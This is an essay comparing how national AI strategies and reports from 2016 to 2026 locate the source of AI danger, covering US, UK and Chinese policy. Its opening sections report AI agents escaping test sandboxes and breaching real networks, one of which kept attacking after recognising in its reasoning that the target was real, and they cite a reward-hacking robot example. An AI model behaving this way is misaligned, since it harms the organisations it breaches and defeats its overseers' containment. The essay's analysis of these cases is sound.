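# Where national AI strategies said the danger of AI comes from, 2016 to 2026

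## Three places a government can say the danger lies

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it. The United States published early examples in 2016, and China followed in 2017. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) counted nearly 20 national plans by February of that year. Much of a typical strategy concerns research funding, skills and industry. It usually also describes what could go wrong, and that description has to start from a source of danger, which may be a criminal, a careless company, or a machine that behaves in a way nobody chose.

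The *source of danger* is whatever a government treats as starting the chain of events that leads to harm. It matters because it suggests who should act. For example, a government has reason to fund police if it is worried about criminals, or laboratories if it is worried about unpredictable machines. Studies comparing national strategies offer some evidence on whether governments then acted on their own diagnosis.

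### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

Ministries, or the staff of a president or prime minister, write strategy documents. A strategy usually has no legal force, so nobody can normally sue a government for neglecting part of it, and the next government can drop it. In China, a plan from the State Council, the country's cabinet, carries more weight because lower officials answer to their superiors for implementing it.

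Outsiders or a special committee write a commissioned report at the request of a government or parliament, which may then ignore it. Governments asked for the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. But according to its disclaimer, the contents do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, though other commissioned reports make many. With or without recommendations, a commissioned report is evidence of what the advisers thought, and it becomes evidence about the government only once ministers adopt some of it.

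A legislature passes a law, which binds even people who never agreed to it, and regulators and courts can punish those who break it. Some texts fall between a strategy and a law. An American executive order, for example, directs federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it. "Policy instrument" here means any concrete thing a government does, such as passing a law, setting a budget, creating a testing institute, prosecuting someone or getting companies to make a voluntary pledge.

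### One break-in, three accounts

Suppose an AI agent, a program that can run commands and log in to machines with little supervision, enters a hospital's network and copies patient records. The hospital's logs might look much the same whatever caused the intrusion.

Perhaps a criminal told the agent to do it. The source is then *human intent*: a person, group or state uses AI to do harm on purpose. Something close to this happened in 2025, when a hacker used a coding agent made by the American developer Anthropic to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some of them in health care. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The obvious remedies are to prosecute the culprit and to have the developer limit access to the tool. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company disrupted the operations it found, tightened its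 safeguards and, where appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. In most of the hacking operations in that report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. The source is still human intent in these cases, because a person wanted the harm and started the attack.

A government can also say the danger lies in *institutional failure*, where a company, agency or market builds, deploys or supervises AI badly without meaning harm. For example, a developer testing an agent's hacking skills on a made-up target might leave the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent might then attack a real hospital. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, the company found that its models had broken into the real systems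 of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither it nor its testing partner had noticed gave them access.

An outside audit might have caught the open connection, and liability for the damage would give a developer a reason to pay for one. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. That seems right for most of what happened, though a developer also has reason to prefer this explanation, since a machine's settings are easier to fix than a model's behaviour. But the open connection does not explain why one of the three models kept attacking after it had identified the target as real in its written reasoning.

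In the last version, the developer sealed the test environment with reasonable care, but the agent got out anyway because the hospital's records happened to help with its assigned task. The source of danger here is *autonomous systems*, meaning the AI system's own behaviour, which nobody intended and people may be unable to stop. In July 2026 the developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described the models' task as a benchmark test of their maximum hacking ability. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, gave the account most newspaper readers saw.

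A prosecutor would find no one who intended the harm. Engineers can patch the flaw, but the next agent may find another. A government that accepts this account would therefore turn to alignment research and to evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. This case fits the account less clearly than the invented one does, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack something.

People disagree about real incidents for this reason. In September 2026 Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a health department website. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, which places the fault with an institution. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, stressed that the model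 had reportedly acted without direct instruction. Netragard's *OpenAI’s Australian Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells security testing, blamed the government's weak security and OpenAI's sloppy test setup, and denied that the AI had gone rogue. These accounts can all be true. Choosing among them requires asking whether a competent test setup would have prevented this breach, and whether it would also prevent the next one.

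### How to place a document

Four questions are enough to sort most strategies and reports:

1. What starts the harm, in the authors' account?
2. Did anyone intend it?
3. What do the authors think would stop it?
4. Who receives money or power as a result?

A strategy's opening text, remedies and budget often point to different dangers. It may open with a paragraph on machines that escape human control and then propose longer sentences for fraud. The remedy and the budget are then better evidence of the government's view than the opening paragraph, which is easy to write. Money for police, intelligence services or export controls suggests that the government sees the danger in human intent. New powers for regulators, auditors and courts suggest concern about institutional failure. A government that funds a testing institute or alignment research is probably worried about autonomous systems.

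That last inference needs care, because one instrument can serve several purposes. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Those tests evaluated the models, but the danger they addressed came from people who might use the models to do harm. To tell where a testing institute locates the danger, one therefore has to look at what it tests for.

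Researchers who score policy documents also have to distinguish a brief mention of a risk from substantial coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 3 for how well a document covers each type of risk. A brief mention of a few sentences at most earns a 2, while a 3 requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments on a harsher scale, with 0 for no mention, 1 for a reference, 2 for some provision against the risk and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average across all risk categories was 0.64, below the score for a reference. One person's scores in a forum post are weak evidence for the exact figure, but the scale is good because it reserves the top score for enforceable provisions.

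The 1-to-3 scores come from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used language models to classify more than 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the models tended to credit a document with covering a risk when it only used governance language. Strategies are full of such language, so a named agency, a deadline or a sum of money is more reliable evidence that a strategy addresses a risk.

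### How published classifications divide the same ground

The three sources overlap with older schemes but match none of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from a division already common in 2019, between *misuse*, where people use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and *accident*, where systems behave in unintended ways. They objected that both cover only the last step before the harm, so they added *structure*, the incentives and pressures that surround the people making decisions. Their test for a structural risk is whether it would stay about the same if one person had behaved differently.

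Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that regulation and liability were also needed, because the pressure would have remained.

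Uber's case is a good example of institutional failure. Structure is a broader category than institutional failure because it also includes harm that happens when every organisation does its job. For instance, AI might make an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles easier to find and so tempt a frightened but well-meaning government to strike first.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking, follow from widespread use. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale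 harm from the most capable general-purpose models.) The report has no separate category for careless institutions. Its chapter on risk management covers developers' incentives to withhold information and put speed first, so the report treats institutions mainly as a reason why remedies fail.

The International AI Safety Report devotes about 26 pages of its risk chapter to malicious use, 13 to malfunctions and 12 to systemic risks. These page counts are not a reliable ranking of the dangers, because the report describes the evidence as uneven and there is more to report about criminals than about loss of control.

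The most detailed scheme belongs to Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, who collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They coded most of these by entity (did a human or an AI system cause the risk?), by intent (was it an expected result of pursuing a goal?) and by timing (did it arise before or after deployment?). Applied to the hospital, the published schemes give roughly these answers:

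| Cause of the break-in | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal ordered it | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| The developer left a test environment open | Accident, or structure if competition had rushed the testers | Malfunction, for want of a closer category | Human, unintentional, before deployment |
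| The agent took a route nobody foresaw | Accident | Malfunction | AI; intentional if the break-in was an expected step towards its goal |

The word "intentional" can be misleading in this coding. If a company knowingly sells a discriminatory product because fixing it would cost too much, the discrimination is an expected result and would presumably count as intentional. Under the three-source scheme, however, it is an institutional failure, as long as the company did not want the discrimination for its own sake.

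The March 2026 version attributes 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, while the other 21% are ambiguous or arise from both together. (The shares sum to more than 100% because of rounding, and one passage gives the human share as 37%.) Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. About 62% of risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it, so the open test environment falls in an area with few entries. These figures count entries in lists. Slattery and colleagues did not measure how likely or severe any risk is, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

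MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated tally, attributes 51% of reported incidents to an intentional cause, and 57% of those reported in 2025 to malicious actors. Most of the malicious incidents in the full set were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These figures don't establish that governments should worry about criminals first, because victims of fraud tend to notice it, while other harms can go undetected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its stray tests had not detected the intrusions.

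### Weapons, surveillance and races

Some dangers fit more than one category, and autonomous weapons are the clearest example. Slattery and colleagues file them under malicious actors, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat them as a structural danger, and cite the American defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would turn to such weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. A weapon that picks an unintended target belongs with autonomous systems. The reading test shows only which of these events a given government's drafters put first, not how such weapons should be classified.

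State surveillance is hard to classify because the government writing the strategy may also be conducting the surveillance. Anthropic's misuse report counts systems built to identify and monitor dissidents as malicious use, but a government that runs such a system will call it public safety. Strategies therefore tend to place surveillance under human intent when a foreign state does it. When their own country's police use face recognition badly, they tend to treat it as a problem of procedure, which falls under institutional failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that privacy could also erode without anyone intending harm, because AI makes data cheap to collect and sell.

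Races between companies or states are the hardest danger to classify. After an OpenAI incident, one expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, said the headline was "rogue AI" but the real story was economics, geopolitics and governance. On that view, competition hurries everyone into unsafe choices, which is institutional failure on a large scale, and the remedy is rules that bind all the competitors. A government can also look at the same race and conclude that the danger lies in losing it. It then attributes the danger to human intent, in the form of a rival state's hostile plans, and the remedy is to go faster.

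## 2016 to 2018: the first American and British reports

On 12 October 2016 the White House and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee each published a report on AI. Both reports focused mostly on the danger from systems that had not been tested well enough, and neither recommended a general AI law yet. The American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate science policy. It followed five public workshops and 161 written responses. The British committee began its inquiry for *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy.

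### Unfair and unsafe systems in the White House report

The Council saw unfair decisions and physical accidents as related technical problems, because in both cases engineers are trying to prevent unintended behaviour. Its main example of unfairness was a commercial risk-scoring tool that some American judges used. ProPublica journalists had presented evidence that the tool's scores were racially biased.

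The Council wrote that "unbiased developers with the best intentions can inadvertently produce systems with biased results", rejecting a common assumption at the time that biased software comes from biased programmers. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to spot false names. The model may learn that a first name which appears only once in the data is probably invented, and that rule works across the whole population. But a small ethnic group's distinctive first names will also appear rarely, so the model rejects more of its members' real names. This happens even if the data represent the population accurately, because the group is small.

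Andrew Moore, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, told one workshop that the best protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and write special tests for each. The Council illustrated the need for such tests with a photo-captioning model that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The model had done well in tests of overall accuracy, which could not reveal a rare but terrible mistake.

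On physical safety, the Council worried about systems that work in a laboratory and then meet situations their designers did not foresee. It quoted at length from a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. The robot might disable its own vision or hide the mess under something opaque. Nobody intended either behavior, so the source of danger in this example is the autonomous system.

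The Council recommended better engineering to address such problems. Building bridges, aircraft and power plants had grown from a craft into a mature profession with established ways to prove safety, and the Council wanted AI development to do the same. But it addressed that recommendation to AI professionals and their professional societies, and gave no agency a task. Its fairness recommendations had more force because they applied to federal agencies. Agencies that used AI to make important decisions about individuals should check that the systems were effective and fair, and agencies that funded such systems in states and cities should review their grant terms, which recipients had to follow to get the money.

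The Council paid less attention to people who mean harm. It asked agencies to make AI systems "resilient to intelligent adversaries", and it discussed weapons mainly as a matter of law and procedure. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required senior officials to approve any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Council wanted a single policy for the whole government, consistent with international humanitarian law. It was skeptical of other countries' demand for "meaningful human control", which it called "an undefined term". On this account the danger comes mostly from institutional failure, with a military skipping its own reviews, although the Council's wish to control proliferation implies some concern about what other states would do.

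The report proposed no new regulator. For products already covered by existing rules, it said officials should first ask whether those rules were adequate, and should look for ways to lower the cost of compliance. The Council wanted more money for research, on top of the roughly $1.1 billion the government spent on unclassified AI work in 2015. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. On the reading test's four questions, the White House attributed the danger to institutional failure, with some attention to autonomous systems, and researchers would have received most of the benefit.

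### Why the White House set superintelligence aside

The Council considered the possibility that machines could exceed human intelligence and escape human control, but concluded that such long-term worries should have "little impact on current policy".

Part of the argument was about timing. The Council accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, was at least decades away. The letter at the front of the report called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years (before 2036). Yet the Council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's estimate. The Council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than chance.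 That is a good reason to distrust such surveys, but also to distrust the confident forecast of "decades" that the Council had accepted.

The Council made a better argument when it claimed that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that fixing existing security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle worse ones, and that the government could meanwhile fund research on the longer term. This is true of much safety work, since methods for verifying a self-driving car could also help with more capable systems, but not of measures worth taking only if the fears are justified, such as checking before release whether a model can evade shutdown. In 2016 no model could plausibly have done that, so the Council lost little by leaving such checks out.

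Its advice therefore depended on someone noticing when circumstances had changed. The Council recommended that officials track milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when they were close to one. Researchers at the workshops had suggested several milestones, including transfer learning, where a skill learned for one task carries over to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian. Language models have long since passed that milestone. The Council also foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, but it left the companies' reporting voluntary.

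### The companion research plan

A second document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federally funded research. One of its seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Most of that strategy covered explanation, verification and protection against attack, but it ended with long-term safety and value alignment. The plan raised the possibility that software could one day rewrite and improve itself. It called for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' goals, ways to confine a system during evaluation, and ways for a system to infer what people value.

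The White House named loss of control as a research topic in the same month that it told policymakers to give the subject little weight. These positions are compatible because the main report also favoured some long-term research. The plan's list was unusually specific for its time. It included confinement during evaluation, which failed in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test.

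The next two administrations kept the plan and updated it. Under President Donald Trump, the White House's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with universities, companies and allies. President Joe Biden's administration issued the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The plan was easy to keep because it committed nobody to much. The 2019 version set expectations for the government's research as a whole and did not define agendas for individual agencies.

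### What Washington did next

The Executive Office of the President carried out one recommendation almost at once, publishing a follow-up report on automation and jobs before Barack Obama left office. Most of the other recommendations passed to the next administration, which had different priorities.

In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI. It directed agencies to prioritize AI research within their existing budgets, share more data and computing power, and train workers. It also called for a plan to protect the American advantage in AI from strategic competitors and foreign adversaries. Under the reading test, the clearest source of danger in the order is human intent, specifically that of rival states. The order also implied that Americans might adopt AI too slowly, because they distrusted it or because regulation hindered it. That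 worry doesn't fit any of the three sources of danger well, since the loss would come from AI not being built.

As a result of the order, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for regulators in November 2020. The office set out ten principles, told agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and asked them to consider alternatives to regulation. Much of this continued Obama's policy of starting from existing rules, but the emphasis had shifted from protecting the public without stifling innovation to avoiding needless precaution. Agencies had until May 2021 to publish plans for following the guidance. Biden was president by then, and most agencies missed the deadline.

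The same order asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to plan the government's work on technical standards for AI. Congress then directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sets out how organisations should identify, measure and act on AI risks and assign responsibility for them, so it treats the danger as coming from institutions that build or use AI carelessly, as the 2016 report mostly did. Nobody can punish a company for ignoring the framework, so it could not score a 3 on Franklin's scale, which reserves that top score for provisions with enforcement.

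A December 2020 executive order returned to fairness in the government's own systems, requiring civilian agencies to list their uses of AI and check them against a set of principles. The single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons seems to have lapsed. The Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, but it applies only to the Pentagon.

### The Commons committee and its missing Commission

Like the White House, British members of parliament began with the problem of how to know that a system will do what its makers intended. Innovate UK, a public funding agency, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that nobody had a clear way to verify systems whose behaviour changes over time. The members also discussed AlphaGo, the program from the London company DeepMind that beat a Go champion in March 2016. AlphaGo played one move so strange that commentators thought it had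 malfunctioned, and neither the program nor its makers could fully explain it. Such explanations matter more in medicine than in a board game, because a patient might reasonably want to know why a program had recommended a treatment.

The committee came close to discussing loss of control several times. It noted that DeepMind was working with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to resist. It also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but made no recommendation in response. Its own list of serious issues consisted of verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, nearly all of which concern duties that a company or public body could neglect.

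The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". It proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, to develop principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study threats to human survival were among those who had asked for a commission. They had in mind Baroness Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The committee's proposal suited people worried about autonomous systems, but the problems it gave the commission to work on were mostly institutional failures.

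The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. Three days later, the British Academy (2017) welcomed in a statement the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. The government did not set up a standing Commission, though a different advisory body later took on part of the job proposed for it.

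### A review about growth

Ministers were more enthusiastic about a government-commissioned review of how to expand Britain's AI industry, which the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti delivered in October 2017. Their best-known proposal was the data trust, an arrangement that defines the rights and responsibilities of parties sharing data. They also wanted universities to use clearer and more uniform terms when licensing research to new companies.

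The review contains little about the danger of AI, because it was mainly concerned with ending a shortage of data and skilled people. It proposed data trusts, which protect sensitive records, so misuse of data appears in the background as something that might make people unwilling to share. The government accepted the idea of data trusts and made the Turing Institute the national institute for AI as well as data science. The advice was unsurprisingly well received, since it offered money and opportunities and called for almost no restrictions.

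### The Lords and the government's reply

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence held a wider inquiry and published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, a few weeks after the Villani report in France. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, presented Britain's opportunity as an ethical one in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The peers worried about machines, criminals and companies, and the government answered them point by point in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

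| Danger | What the Lords wanted | The government's reply, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice in training data | A funding competition for tools that audit datasets, with applications by spring 2019 | Accepted that data can encode bias and promised work with the Turing Institute, but no competition |
| Decisions that nobody can explain | No system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can explain its decisions | Warned that too much stress on transparency could deter useful AI, especially in medicine |
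| Data monopolies | A review of big technology companies' control of data | Pointed to a consultation and to the competition regulator's new data team |
| Criminal misuse of research | Grant applicants to show how they would prevent misuse | The main research funder agreed, but would use its existing ethics checks |
| Harm from systems that change as they learn | A Law Commission study of who is liable | Would involve the Law Commission "as appropriate" |
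| Autonomous weapons | A new British definition within eight months | "No plans to change the definition" |

The peers identified institutional failure most often. They feared that systems trained on unrepresentative data would "reflect the wider prejudices of societies past and present", and that a few companies, mostly American, would own the data that British start-ups needed. They pointed next most often to human intent, when they discussed criminal misuse, data sabotage and the distortion of public opinion. They also briefly considered autonomous systems, imagining an algorithm that "learns and evolves of its own accord" and then causes harm. But they asked who would be liable afterwards, and clear liability rules are a more reliable way to compensate victims than to control machines.

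The most serious disagreement was over how fully an AI system's decisions had to be explained. The peers accepted that nobody could yet fully explain the decisions of deep neural networks, and said that some uses might have to be delayed as a result. The health department objected that many of the most important medical applications, including diagnosis, would rely on these networks. It preferred partial explanations, such as showing how much weight a program gave to each piece of information. The department had a point, since a delay could harm patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis, but its position also meant that hospitals would have to demand less explanation for the tools they wanted most.

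The dispute over how to define autonomous weapons had practical consequences. Britain's armed forces defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A missile that chose its own target without understanding anything would presumably fall outside that definition, so a government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build such a missile. The peers complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments and weakened Britain's influence in international talks.

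The Lords wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and ministers agreed. Ministers preferred to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators, and offered a £10 million fund to help regulators develop new approaches. They refused to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for AI companies, saying the fund favoured no sector.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI

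The government's main institutional response was to create two bodies. The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, coordinated policy and promoted adoption. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was to consult the public, study the effects of data and AI, and help find gaps in existing regulation. In its 2018 reply to the Lords, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy referred many of their concerns to these bodies and to a planned AI Council of outside advisers, which let ministers welcome recommendations without deciding whether to follow them.

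The Centre's first two major reviews, on bias in algorithmic decisions and on how online platforms target people, show that it saw the danger as coming mainly from institutional failure. The government had intended to give the Centre a basis in law but never did, so it could only give advice, which companies could ignore.

The Lords returned to the subject in December 2020 and warned against complacency. UK ministers replied in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that they took the warning seriously. The Office for AI later helped write that year's national strategy. In February 2024 the government absorbed the Office into its technology department and renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

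## 2017 to 2023: China's development plan and its rules for algorithms

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is mostly industrial policy, with short passages on danger. A little over four years later Chinese regulators began to issue binding rules for algorithms, while the American and British governments still relied mostly on advice and voluntary frameworks. Much of the content of the Chinese rules came from sources other than the plan's safety passages.

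### What the State Council planned

Four specialists in Chinese technology policy produced the standard English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council set three deadlines, each with targets for technology, industry and regulation:

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
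| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | First system of laws and norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) | More complete laws, norms and policies |

In one paragraph of the plan's opening chapter, the State Council called AI a disruptive technology that could change employment, unsettle the law, violate privacy and strain international relations, and so affect economic security and social stability. It told officials to take precautions early and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

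The paragraph attributes the harms to the spread of the technology and mentions no criminal, careless company or runaway machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described similar structural risks two years later. The State Council wrote at greater length about the danger of falling behind. It said that China lacked original work in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that other countries were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their national security.

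The remedies in the plan's fifth chapter mostly address institutional failure. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, a way to trace responsibility for an AI system's actions, and early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. Supervisors would hold designers accountable and watch how people applied the finished systems. Testers would develop methods for judging a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

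The chapter also contains a promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The phrase presumably borrows from Marx, who thought workers' products could come to confront them as an alien power. This is the closest the plan comes to naming autonomous systems as a source of danger, but it does not define the phrase or set a deadline for the work.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) points out that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. "Controllable" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify who has control. It can refer to technical control, where an operator can make a system do what they want and stop when told to, or political control, where the state controls how the technology affects public order and whom the country depends on for it.

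The political sense of "secure and controllable" is older than the plan. Chinese officials had used the phrase about computer networks since at least 2008, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). In September 2014 it became the basis of rules for banks' computer systems. The rules required certain products to use Chinese-owned intellectual property and suppliers to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. A router could do exactly what the bank wanted and still break the rules because a foreign company held the rights to its software. Beijing suspended the rules in 2015 after the American government objected.

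Several passages of the plan support the political reading because they treat AI as an instrument of control. In one sentence, the State Council asked officials to occupy the "commanding heights" of technology and to keep applications secure and controllable. Just before the risk paragraph, it praised AI's ability to detect changes in the thinking and psychology of groups, and called AI irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. It also wanted video analysis, biometric identification and new police products.

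The passages on testing, traceability and interpretability support the technical reading, since engineers need all three to find out why a system goes wrong. The risk paragraph fits the political reading better, because the State Council applied "controllable" to the *development* of AI and the effects it listed were on government, the economy and society. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, has argued that the Chinese government's idea of cybersecurity likewise differs from the Western one and reflects the country's political system.

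Both senses of the phrase were still in use in 2025. China Daily reported that a cybersecurity professor had used it about runaway AI that could threaten human survival. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) described a new testing standard that listed violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks.

### Human control in the principles and norms

In February 2019 the government created an expert committee on AI governance to address legal and ethical problems, according to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. The committee had links to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan. The committee published eight principles that June. Experts quoted in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) expected scientists and lawmakers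 to use them as a framework.

The committee applied "controllable" to AI in general and, in a technical sense, to AI systems. Under the fifth principle in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), developers should make systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and harder to tamper with. The committee also wanted a mechanism to divide responsibilities among developers, users and beneficiaries, but did not specify the shares. It prohibited malicious uses and called for research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI". All three sources of danger therefore appear in two pages, and the committee did not rank them.

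The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 were more definite about human control. Under them, people should be able to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and stop the system. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the last of these as a right to "terminate" a system. A second translation, filed as the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses the weaker "suspend". It also uses "meaningful human control" where CSET's has only "human control". The White House had dismissed the longer phrase as undefined in 2016, and the committee did not define control either.

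The norms make people ultimately responsible for what AI does, so a company could not blame its algorithm. Developers should build systems that people can switch off, and suppliers should prepare emergency plans and be ready to help others intervene when a system fails. Officials who manage AI must not abuse their power to infringe people's rights, an unusual admission that the state could be a source of danger. However, violating the norms was not in itself illegal, and CSET noted that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishment.

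### Recommendation algorithms, 2022

The binding rules came from a different part of the state, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This internet regulator belongs to both the Communist Party and the government, and its main job has always been to control online content. On 31 December 2021, the CAC and three other agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the provisions apply broadly, covering algorithms that personalise, rank, filter or generate what people see online, as well as those that dispatch work.

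The company providing the service is responsible for complying with the rules. If its algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file a self-assessment and basic details in a new algorithm registry within ten working days of starting the service. It must also carry out a security assessment. The public sees only part of each filing. Sheehan found from the CAC's user manual that the regulator privately asks which datasets trained the algorithm and whether they include biometric information.

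The rules for algorithms cover a wide range of harms, from threats to national security and fake news to addiction, unfair pricing and fraud against the elderly. Companies whose algorithms schedule workers must protect those workers' pay and rest. Most of these harms are institutional failures, in which a company puts profit before its users or staff. But the rules on trending topics also show the political meaning of control. A company may not manipulate lists of popular searches to influence public opinion, yet it must fill the same lists with content that fits "mainstream value orientations", so the ban applies to steering opinion in a direction the state has not approved.

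The fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) where no other law sets the penalty, so an order to stop updating its content is a greater threat to a large platform. The final version also dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags, although the 2019 principles had called for an end to discrimination.

### Synthetic media, 2023

The next rules, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), dealt with "deep synthesis", which means using AI to generate or alter text, sound, images or video. The CAC and two ministries signed them in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. They placed duties on more groups than the earlier rules did. Service providers have the most duties, but the firms that supply their technology must also file in the registry, app stores must check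 that services have complied, and users must not make fake news or remove labels.

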